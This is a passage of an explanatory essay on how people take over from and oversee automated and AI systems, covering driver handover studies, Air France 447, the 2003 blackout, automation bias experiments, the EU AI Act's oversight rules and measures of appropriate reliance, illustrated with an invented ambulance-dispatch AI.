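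In a 2014 experiment by Natasha Merat and colleagues, 46 experienced drivers took over at 70 mph. Morgan, Alford and Parkhurst (2016) report in *Handover Issues in Autonomous Driving* that the drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady the car within its lane, whether it handed over at regular intervals or after they had looked away from the road. Schwarz gives similar figures of about 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 to stabilise the car completely.

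Even a minute of automation can delay a driver's reaction. In *Engaging with Highly Automated Driving*, Louw, Merat and Jamson had 16 young drivers follow another car, which then moved aside to reveal a stationary vehicle 6.5 seconds ahead. After a minute of automation, they began to steer later than when they had been driving themselves, and then swerved more sharply, even if they had spent that minute watching the road. Nobody crashed, but each driver went through the same kind of event many times and could learn what to expect.

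These drivers can't have lost skill in one minute. Louw and colleagues conclude that physically controlling the car matters most for staying in the loop. If they are right, telling supervisors to pay attention will not be enough to keep them ready to take over.

### Why hands return before understanding

Pampel and colleagues tested sixteen drivers in a simulated motorway traffic jam, with automation holding the car at 40 mph. The drivers had 5 seconds' warning of the handover on some drives and 50 seconds' on others. They could not take over early, and on half the drives they were playing Tetris on a tablet when the warning came. The traffic cleared just before they took control, so a driver who understood the new situation would speed up.

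After the long warning, drivers averaged 63.9 mph over the next minute, compared with 60.7 mph after the short one. The gap narrowed towards the end of the minute, which suggests the drivers with the short warning were catching up. Speed is an indirect sign of understanding, since a driver might understand the situation and choose to be careful. The length of the warning had no clear effect on measures of how drivers scanned the road.

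Unexpectedly, drivers who had not been playing the game wandered more in their lane at first, and after the short warning some of this wandering lasted up to 25 seconds. Pampel and colleagues suggest that the game kept the players alert, or that the others were turning the wheel to try to switch the automation off. With only 16 drivers, it is hard to choose between these explanations.

It makes sense that drivers generally regain control of the steering before they understand the traffic around them, because the two depend on different kinds of information. An experienced driver turns the wheel, sees the car move and corrects without much thought. To decide whether to change lanes, the driver must watch the other cars for a while to learn where they are, how fast they are moving and what they are likely to do. In an earlier German experiment that Pampel and colleagues describe, four seconds'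 warning was enough for adequate basic control, but drivers approaching a closed lane changed lanes in better time with eight.

### From cars to ships and control rooms

Ships offer an example closer to a control room. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 captains about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. No AI was involved, but a captain who has been asleep or doing paperwork knows as little about what is happening as the supervisor of an automated ship would.

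The captains estimated that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand enough to make decisions. For routine calls the average was 6.1 minutes. The longest estimates were 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 for a routine call. More experienced captains did not report being faster. Nine captains estimated five minutes for an emergency, and eight of them had last served on container ships. At 18 knots, such a ship covers 1.5 nautical miles in that time.

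Captains recalling their most stressful call estimated that they had had 8.1 minutes on average before it was too late, and had used 3.1 of them. That average margin of five minutes would not help a captain who was called with two minutes left. The estimates are also recollections from a small group of volunteers, and people who lost a ship may be less likely to fill in a questionnaire. They include the walk to the bridge, which a controller already at a desk wouldn't need.

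In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 captains described the junior officer's handover as effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge's messages and alarms. A colleague can answer questions and mention something that no alarm covers. Language models might eventually do some of this, but the ship study did not test them.

The times below measure different achievements, so they don't form a single scale. But they show that understanding a large system can take much longer than taking over its controls.

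| Person taking over | What the person had achieved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Driver in a simulator | A first movement of the controls | Usually a few seconds |
| Driver in Merat's experiment | Steady steering | 35 to 40 seconds |
| Ship's captain in an emergency, by own estimate | Ready to make decisions | About 3 minutes |
| Operator of a manual plant before a shift | A feel for the process | 15 to 30 minutes |
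| Engineers at NATS, with their supplier's help | A remedy for the fault | Almost 4.5 hours |

Takeover times measured in cars don't apply to control rooms. A driver takes over one vehicle and can see most of what matters through the windscreen, while a supervisor in an emergency call centre may take over dozens of cases at once and has to find out from records what the AI told each caller. A driver's mistakes also show within a second or two, but a dispatcher who sends an ambulance to the wrong street may not learn of it for ten minutes. And a grid operator often can't act alone, because opening a line or starting a generator may require a call to another control room.

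Control room operators often have more time than drivers before a failure causes harm. A water tank may take hours to run dry, while a car at 70 mph covers more than 30 metres every second. Bainbridge thought operators could shut a process down manually if it could be left alone for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. For failures that do damage within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

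### Air France 447

A takeover is even harder when the instruments give conflicting readings. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors. The readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot, a conventional system with no machine learning, disconnected and handed the aircraft to the pilots because it no longer had usable speed data.

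An alarm alerted the pilots at once, and one of them took the controls within seconds and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to keep it in the air. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose to regain speed, but this crew never identified the problem. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

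The faulty speed readings lasted less than a minute, but by the time they ended the crew had lost track of what the aircraft was doing. The stall warning added to the confusion because it stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers treated it as invalid. Lowering the nose was the correct action, but it could start the warning again by raising the speed.

According to Pampel and colleagues, the official investigation found that the crew were initially unaware of the aircraft's state and so could not intervene appropriately. They also cite an analysis by Paul Salmon and colleagues (2016), who thought this put too much weight on the pilots and that the whole system had lost situation awareness, starting with the aircraft's own equipment. The two accounts are compatible, and Salmon's is more useful to a designer. An automated system that hands over because its data have become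 unreliable will usually pass those same data to a person, who has had less time to judge them.

### How quickly do skills fade?

The investigators of flight 447 also pointed to a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude. A person who has lost track of a situation may recover within minutes, given good information, but even 50 minutes' warning will not give them a skill they have lost or never had.

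The most discussed recent evidence that AI can erode skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use machine-learning software that marks suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres in Poland that introduced such software. It compares examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

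Before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The drop of six percentage points matters because a missed adenoma can become a cancer that early removal would have prevented.

The study was observational, however, so it can't show that the software caused the drop. The total number of colonoscopies at the centres rose from 795 to 1,382 over the same period, which may have left doctors more tired or hurried. Patients examined without AI in the later period may also have differed from the earlier patients in ways that the statistical adjustments missed.

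Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. They may have kept the skill but searched less carefully because they were used to software pointing things out. That would be closer to complacency than to skill loss, and a reminder might correct it faster than retraining would. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, or whether the doctors would have recovered after a few weeks without the software.

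The result is therefore a warning, but it is weaker evidence than its headline figures suggest. It also comes from planned examinations, where the doctor knew from the start that no AI would help, while the crew in the invented city would have no such notice. The crew's first members would have sorted calls by hand for years before the AI arrived, and could probably do so again after a few confused minutes. A recruit who joined five years after it arrived might never have sorted a busy queue that way, and would have to learn during the storm.

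## Why do people stop checking a system that is usually right?

The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study may have grown complacent rather than less skilled. In an AI-run service, complacency can delay a handover indefinitely. If the system fails without raising an alarm, people find out only by checking its output, and they tend to check less when it is usually right. Researchers have found this among students and professionals, but they disagree about whether to call it a fault. Someone with several tasks has good reason to neglect the one that rarely needs attention, but the habit can outlast the conditions that made it sensible.

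### Errors of omission and commission

Complacency means checking a system too little, and automation bias means relying on its advice instead of looking for information oneself. Both lead to mistakes, which researchers divide into two kinds. In an error of omission, the system gives no warning and the person misses the problem too. In an error of commission, the system gives wrong advice and the person follows it without checking, or even though other evidence contradicts it.

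It is an omission error if the invented city's AI leaves a heart attack in the "can wait" list and nobody opens the call. It is a commission error if the AI suggests the wrong one of two streets with the same name and the dispatcher sends an ambulance there, even though the caller mentioned a landmark near the other. Commission errors can involve whole organisations. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives the example of the UK Post Office. Managers there found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing than that the accounting system, which was not an AI, was faulty, and the system's errors led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters.

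Researchers distinguish complacency from automation bias in slightly different ways. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency, whereas others count both kinds of error as results of bias. Control room staff can at least check wrong advice, but to catch an omission they have to look for a problem the system hasn't flagged.

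### What happened when an aid missed something

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes the classic experiment on complacency. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine, not an AI in today's sense, checked for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions it caught stayed constant for some participants, either high or low, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

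After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at spotting the malfunctions it missed than people whose routine varied in reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, people spotted the malfunctions very efficiently in both cases. The problem therefore seems to require both a predictable system and other work that competes for attention. Call-takers in a storm have plenty of other work, and they will have learned what to expect from the AI over months of calm evenings.

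Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each dealt with 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half had the computer, and the researchers told them that it could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

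The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed this bad advice 3.92 times on average, and nearly a quarter of them followed it every time.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Removing the aid would have prevented one kind of error but led to more errors of another kind. A manager who looked only at the overall score would not notice the errors that the aid caused.

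The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. They still relied on it too much, which shows that people can rely on a system more than they trust it. Those who made more errors tended to agree that the aid had let them hand over responsibility for watching the gauges and map. Warning such people that the system can fail may do little good, because they already believe it can.

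### Experts, colleagues and instructions

These participants were students with nothing at stake, but a review of the research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Complacency appeared when manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention, and simple practice did not overcome it. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and the review concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it.

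They attribute both problems mainly to limited attention. People give less of it to an automated task that seems to be going well when they also have a manual task that needs constant correction. Sometimes people look at the right instrument but don't take in what it shows. Requiring staff to open every record would not help much in that case, since they could do so without noticing anything.

A second person may help less than expected. In another experiment in her NASA report, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found no detectable difference in either kind of error. One reason may be that the second student in each pair, the co-pilot, also had arithmetic problems to solve. A second person in a control room is usually busy too. Skitka adds that a related study of two-person crews of real pilots also found automation bias.

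The same experiment suggests that the review's conclusion about instructions is too broad. The researchers told some students that they could verify the aid's advice, told others that they must, and explained to a third group the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Students who heard the explanation made 2.59 commission errors on average out of a possible six, compared with 3.84 among those told only that they could verify. Ordering students to verify had no reliable effect, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" on the screen beside each piece of advice.

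No instruction reduced omission errors, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same difference between the two kinds of error in the published version of the study. This is probably because each piece of advice reminds people of the warning, but nothing reminds them when an alarm fails to appear. Warnings about automation bias might therefore be better at helping a dispatcher catch a wrong address than at helping them notice a caller the AI has put in the wrong queue.

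### Do people check AI tools more carefully?

More recent studies have found similar behaviour with machine learning. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters each assess 44 job applications. Recruiters who received recommendations from a better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with a worse one. This suggests that improving a model can make the person and machine perform worse together.

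Language models can have a similar effect. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested business consultants with and without GPT-4. On one task, chosen because it was beyond the model's abilities, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those who worked without it. That number depends on the model and the task, and today's models might well solve the problem. But consultants could easily accept a persuasive wrong answer from a newer model on a harder problem. Radiologists at all experience levels have also done worse when researchers showed them wrong suggestions that supposedly came from an AI.

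Even people who know a system well can stop checking it. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot, which steers the car but requires the driver to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues quote an email in which he admitted to driving past exits because he was absorbed in emails or calls. US safety regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a part.

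The volume of AI output adds to the problem. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a synthesis of research from several fields, describes how researchers and teachers who receive more and more AI output may gradually start approving it without evaluating it properly. It also warns that fluent, confident output can lead people to accept flawed conclusions too early. Older alarms and gauges could not persuade people in this way, so results from the 1990s may understate the risk of commission errors with language models.

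### The case for checking rarely

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to the way researchers used the word "complacency". They argued that a person with several displays can't watch them all at once, so the best plan is to look at each one as often as its risk of trouble justifies. For a very reliable system, that means seldom. Even a person who follows this plan perfectly will miss some failures between looks, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher must work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often.

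The word used to describe a failure to check affects what happens after an accident. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, Moray and Inagaki object that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect a signal. Alberdi (2009) similarly argues that the term "over-reliance" misrepresents why people miss things and leads organisations to favour training and new procedures, which do not address all the causes.

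*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to supply the missing standard for a flight simulation by calculating the best way to divide attention among the tasks, and compared this with data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, which fits the usual account. But they became more efficient over time, and complacency should have made them less so. The model also implied that the best pattern of checking did not depend on how reliable the automation was, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a reliable system needs fewer checks. This result may hold only for that simulation.

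Researchers can also ask what a person needs to see before accepting a particular diagnosis. In a 2008 study of a simulated process plant, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey worked out which readings would confirm each fault that an automated aid reported. They found that people acted on the aid's diagnosis without checking all of those readings. The list of readings meets the demand for a standard, though Moray could answer that skipping one is still sensible if the aid is nearly always right and time is short.

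The dispute is largely about whether the expected benefit of a check justifies the effort it takes, and Moray and Inagaki seem right about that. Their argument is less reassuring for the operator of a public service, because the benefit depends on how well the system is working, and in a silent failure nobody knows that the system's performance has changed.

### When a sensible habit becomes a dangerous one

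The invented ambulance service shows how this can happen. The storm brings 240 calls an hour, 48 of them urgent. Suppose the AI normally catches 95 per cent of urgent calls and wrongly marks 5 per cent of the other 192 as urgent. Then something about the storm, perhaps noise on the line, cuts its catch rate to 70 per cent while its false alarm rate stays the same.

| | AI working normally | AI failing silently |
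|---|---|---|
| Urgent calls that the AI catches | 95% | 70% |
| Calls marked urgent, per hour | 55 | 43 |
| Share of those calls that really are urgent | 83% | 78% |
| Urgent calls marked "can wait", per hour | 2.4 | 14.4 |
| Share of "can wait" calls that are urgent | 1.3% | 7.3% |

Suppose also that checking one "can wait" call takes 6 minutes of a call-taker's time, and that the service values finding a hidden emergency as highly as 300 minutes of that time. A check is worthwhile if

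chance that the call is urgent × 300 > 6

which means a chance above 2 per cent. While the AI is working normally the chance is 1.3 per cent, so on average a check costs 6 minutes and brings a benefit worth about 4. A call-taker who leaves those calls alone is making good use of the time. During the failure the chance is 7.3 per cent and the average benefit is worth about 22 minutes. Leaving the calls alone is now a mistake, though the call-taker is doing exactly what was right an hour earlier.

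The crew is unlikely to notice the change, because all the evidence of the failure is in the list that nobody opens. The crew can handle 60 calls an hour, so a drop from 55 urgent calls to 43 feels like a lighter workload. The calls it answers also look much the same as before, because about four in five still turn out to be urgent.

These results depend on invented values. If finding a hidden emergency were worth 500 minutes, checks would be worthwhile whenever the chance of finding one exceeded 1.2 per cent, and the crew should have been checking all along. Even at 300 minutes, checks become worthwhile if the AI's catch rate falls from 95 to about 92 per cent. A service would struggle to detect such a small decline during a storm, so it can't safely decide how much to check by assuming the AI is as accurate as it was last month.

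The calculation also leaves out what a check reveals about the AI, as well as about the caller. With spare capacity for 17 calls an hour, the crew could find only one or two of the 14 hidden emergencies that arrive in that time. But if it checked 20 "can wait" calls at random, it would have a 44 per cent chance of finding two or more urgent ones during the failure, compared with about 3 per cent while the AI was working normally. Finding two would be a good reason to suspect the AI and call for help. Some checking can therefore be worthwhile even when each check seems a waste of time if judged only by its benefit to the caller.

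### The August 2003 blackout

To a grid operator, an alarm that has stopped working looks the same as one with nothing to report. On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the northeastern and midwestern United States and Ontario lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout*, traced the start of the collapse to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy used conventional software, not AI, to help run its grid.

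Some time after 14:14, the program that warned FirstEnergy's operators of trouble on the grid stalled without giving any sign. The server it ran on failed at 14:41, and the backup took over the program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. Technicians received an automatic page about the servers and had restarted them by 15:08, but they did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working, and the operators did not know that the alarms had stopped.

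Between 15:05 and 15:42, three of the company's high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and switched off, each adding to the load on the remaining lines. No alarm sounded. The operators could have checked their screens for changes, but they normally relied on alarms to detect them, so they took the silence to mean that nothing had changed.

They also had warnings from outside. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, rang about a line between the two companies that had briefly switched off and on again, and at 15:19 it rang back to say it had confirmed this. FirstEnergy's operator replied that there had been no alarm and that he saw no problem. The control room did not recognise that its computer system was not working properly until about 15:42. Shortly before 16:06 another major line failed, and the collapse spread across the region within about seven minutes. The task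 force concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that line failed could have prevented the collapse.

The argument for checking only rarely partly excuses these operators. At 14:20 they had no hint of trouble, so it was reasonable to watch for alarms and get on with other work. After the first phone call, a problem was much more likely, and a check would have taken a few minutes. Instead, the operators showed automation bias. They discounted the caller's evidence because no alarm had sounded, when they should have used it to question whether the alarm was reliable. This turned an error of omission into a refusal of help.

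The operators were only partly at fault. The task force also criticised FirstEnergy for failing to keep trees away from its lines and for having no proper procedure for telling operators that a computer system was down. Much of what looked like inattention in the control room began with technicians who knew about the server failures and didn't tell the operators.

### What European law asks of overseers

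The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias in Article 14, which covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that classify emergency calls or prioritise ambulance dispatch, and systems that serve as safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system in a safe state. They must be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and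 support.

None of this applies yet. The duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as sorting emergency calls, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

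The experiments suggest that teaching people about automation bias will help with only part of the problem. Students who learned about it followed bad advice less often than other students, but they missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce. FirstEnergy's operators needed to know that their alarms had stopped, and knowing about automation bias would not have told them. Article 14's requirement that people be able to detect malfunctions addresses this more closely, but it sets no figure for how many malfunctions an overseer should catch, or how quickly.

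### Can people do what the law expects?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared 41 policies that call for human oversight with research on how people work with algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, because they can't reliably tell good output from bad. He argued that such policies can do harm, since an agency can point to the human overseer to justify using an algorithm it should never have adopted.

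Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed, before putting it into use. The public could then review and approve the plan. In the invented city, the ambulance service would have to show that its crew could find misplaced urgent calls during a storm, and the figures above suggest that the crew would find very few.

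Research on attention gives Green some support. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary that draws on psychology and neuroscience, argues that perfect vigilance is impossible, even though many dangerous jobs depend on sustained attention. But Article 14 doesn't require perfection, and imperfect oversight can still be useful. The students in Skitka's experiment noticed more than half of the events that their aid failed to announce. A safety case would be badly wrong if it assumed they would notice all of these events or none of them.

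Other scholars accept much of Green's evidence but still support human oversight. Kahn and colleagues concede that a human in the loop can't prevent every accident, but they think organisations can manage automation bias if they work on the system's design and their own policies as well as on the user. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), assumes that overseers are unreliable and proposes institutions to check them. Like Green, they don't expect one attentive person to make an AI system safe.

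In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for its failure, even if they had little control over what happened. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her view, blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France 447, where the public story centred on the pilots' mistakes although the automation had helped create the conditions for them.

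A later prosecution fits her description in part. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car, run by AI, killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. US accident investigators named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but they also faulted Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Prosecutors did not charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

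Vasquez had a brake pedal and a duty to watch the road, so it seems fair to hold her partly responsible. Some evidence also suggests that responsibility makes people more careful. In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants made fewer errors of both kinds when they knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Removing all blame from operators could therefore make automated services less safe. But accountability helps only when people have the time and means to do what they are accountable for. The students could check a gauge by glancing at another part of the screen, whereas a call-taker who has to account for 197 unopened calls an hour would need almost 20 hours to check each hour's calls.

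## How can an operator tell how far to trust a diagnosis?

Call-takers who can't open 197 calls an hour have to accept most of the AI's labels unchecked, so they need to estimate how often the labels are wrong tonight. The AI's past record is a poor guide because it comes mostly from ordinary evenings. A small random sample of its recent output is a better guide, as long as checkers use evidence that the fault can't have affected. Designers have also tried to help people judge individual diagnoses, with mixed results.

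### Why a good average is not enough

Most of the terms researchers use for this problem come from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that applied research on trust between people to machines. One is calibration, which is how closely a person's trust matches what the automation can do. People can trust automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty kept trusting their automated navigation system after it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators distrusted automated controllers that could have helped them and rejected them.

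Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If the ambulance AI's catch rate falls from 95 to 70 per cent and a call-taker's opinion of it drops only from "excellent" to "very good", the resolution is poor.

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or time. A call-taker with high functional specificity might trust the AI on calls about falls but not on calls about strokes. One with high temporal specificity adjusts their trust as the AI's performance changes from hour to hour.

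Temporal specificity, the degree to which an operator's trust follows changes in the AI's reliability over time, matters most in a crisis. Suppose the AI catches 95 per cent of urgent calls in ordinary hours and 70 per cent in storms, and that one hour in a hundred is stormy. Its average over all hours is 94.75 per cent, so a call-taker who always expects 95 per cent will be nearly right on average but will overestimate the AI by 25 percentage points during a storm.

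Designers can make the same mistake. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that estimates its own trustworthiness, compares it with an estimate of the user's trust, and responds when the two differ. After 15 test sessions, they reported that the chatbot's estimate of its own trustworthiness started from a general benchmark score instead of evidence about the task in hand.

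Lee and See also distinguish between knowing how well a system has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. In an unfamiliar emergency, operators have little record of performance to go on, so the other two kinds of knowledge become more useful. A call-taker who knows that the AI works from a transcript can guess, before anyone has found an error, that a noisy line will make it less accurate.

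### Trust and reliance can come apart

A call-taker in a storm may rely on labels without trusting them. Lee and See note that operators may also trust a system but not use it, because they have no time to switch it on or because the effort of doing so outweighs the benefit.

People's reports of how much they rely on an AI are only a rough guide to what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' questionnaire answers about relying on an AI explained about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed its advice. Participants who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on the AI less.

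A manager who wants to know whether staff rely on an AI wisely should look at their decisions. Counting how often they agree with the AI isn't enough, because they can agree with it when it is wrong.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures in 2023, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out in full. Each person judges a case alone, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. The researcher calculates:

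switch rate = cases where the person ends up right ÷ all cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right

keep rate = cases where the person ends up right ÷ all cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong

The switch rate is technically called relative AI reliance, and the keep rate is called relative self-reliance. A perfect score on both is 100 per cent. Someone who always follows the AI has a switch rate of 100 per cent and a keep rate of zero.

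In this invented example, two dispatchers each judge the same 100 calls as urgent or not, and happen to make the same first judgements.

| First judgement | AI's label | Calls | Dispatcher A right in the end | Dispatcher B right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 6 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 81 | 81 |

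Dispatcher A has a switch rate of 75 per cent (15 ÷ 20) and a keep rate of 50 per cent (6 ÷ 12). Dispatcher B has a switch rate of 55 per cent (11 ÷ 20) and a keep rate of 83 per cent (10 ÷ 12). Both finish with 81 correct answers, one more than the AI alone, so a manager who looked only at accuracy would think them equally good.

Dispatcher B would do better than dispatcher A in a storm. Suppose the AI's accuracy falls from 80 to 60 per cent, so that in 100 calls it is right on 15 that the dispatchers first get wrong, and wrong on 27 that they first get right. The AI and both dispatchers are right on another 45. If the dispatchers' two rates stay the same, A will end up right on about 70 calls and B on about 76. The keep rate matters more as a system gets worse, and it is hard to estimate beforehand because an accurate system gives people few wrong answers to resist.

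Experts can be good at judging when to trust an AI's answer. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI systems built on language models. Each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AIs, and then chose a final answer. The teams' initial answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time, and their final answers 81.7 per cent. They kept 98.0 per cent of their correct answers and adopted a correct AI answer 94.4 per cent of the time.

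The 98 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because it seems to count all the correct first answers, including those the AIs agreed with, whereas a keep rate counts only the cases where the advice was wrong. The players also knew the game well and could talk each answer over, which a call-taker with a queue can't do.

### What the measures leave out

In the invented table, the two rates use only 32 of the 100 calls. They leave out the 8 that the dispatcher and the AI both got wrong, which may be the most dangerous because neither gave the other a reason to look again. If a person's first answers always match the AI's, both rates are undefined (zero divided by zero).

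*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and finds that researchers don't agree on what they are measuring. Suppose a dispatcher and an AI both misjudge a call, and the dispatcher then corrects the mistake. This is appropriate reliance under one scheme and "beneficial under-reliance" under another, while Schemmer's two measures leave it out. These differences make it hard to combine results from different studies.

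The experiments also differ from work in a control room. Twenty of the 22 tested people with no expertise in the task, and seven used a simulated AI. Most measured one-off decisions, so they show little about how reliance changes as a system gets worse.

The published rates may also be better than a real crew would achieve, because 20 of the studies had people answer before they saw the advice. The switch and keep rates can't be calculated without this, but answering first may make people more careful, and in most control rooms the label is already on the screen.

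Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to the whole approach because measuring whether trust is well calibrated requires a known right answer, a fixed standard and an agreed set of choices. They imagine a hiker in a storm who asks an AI which of two paths is shorter. The AI answers correctly, and the hiker is right to trust it. But the hiker has asked the wrong question, and is hurt on the shorter path, which has no shelter.

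This objection applies to only part of an operator's job. There is a right answer to whether a valve is open or a caller has had a heart attack, even if nobody learns it until later. But when there are only enough ambulances for half the callers, even an AI with excellent labels can't settle which half should wait, because that question has no right answer.

### What twenty calls can show

In the invented city, urgent calls make up 1.3 per cent of the "can wait" list while the AI is working normally and 7.3 per cent while it is failing silently. If a supervisor picks 20 of those calls at random and has somebody check them,

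chance of finding at least one emergency = 1 − (1 − share of urgent calls)²⁰

The chance of a find is 1 − 0.987²⁰, or 23 per cent, if the AI is working normally, and 1 − 0.927²⁰, or 78 per cent, if it is failing. A find is therefore about 3.4 times as likely when the AI is failing as when it is working normally.

The supervisor's conclusion should also depend on how likely they thought a failure was beforehand. Suppose that, because the storm is unusual and the phone lines are noisy, they start by giving a 10 per cent chance that the AI is failing, which is odds of 1 to 9. Using Bayes' rule, they multiply those odds by 3.4 to get 3.4 to 9, or a 27 per cent chance.

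The supervisor will normally know how many emergencies the sample contained, and that number matters a good deal.

| Emergencies found in 20 calls | Chance if the AI is working normally | Chance if it is failing | Belief that it is failing, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 22% | 3% |
| Exactly one | 20% | 35% | 16% |
| Two or more | 3% | 44% | 64% |

Finding one emergency should therefore make the supervisor only slightly more worried, and is a reason to check another 20 calls. If there are two or more, failure is the more likely explanation. Finding none is reassuring but doesn't rule out failure, since more than one in five samples from a failing system would also contain no emergencies.

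A supervisor's starting belief matters as much as the sample. A supervisor who began at 1 per cent would rise to only about 3 per cent after learning that the sample contained at least one emergency, while one who began at 50 per cent would rise to 77 per cent, so two sensible people can see the same result and disagree about what to do.

The test can mislead, for example if the storm has changed the share of urgent calls. If half the callers had emergencies, instead of one in five, urgent calls would make up 5 per cent of the "can wait" list even if the AI were as accurate as usual, and 64 per cent of samples would contain at least one. The supervisor could notice the change, because the AI would be marking about 120 calls an hour as urgent instead of 55.

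The checker's own mistakes can also make the result unreliable. If a nervous checker wrongly judges one in 20 harmless calls to be urgent, 72 per cent of samples will seem to contain an emergency when the AI is working normally, compared with 92 per cent when it is failing, so finding one is little evidence of a failure. Patients also get worse while they wait, so a call that is urgent at nine o'clock may have been labelled correctly at eight.

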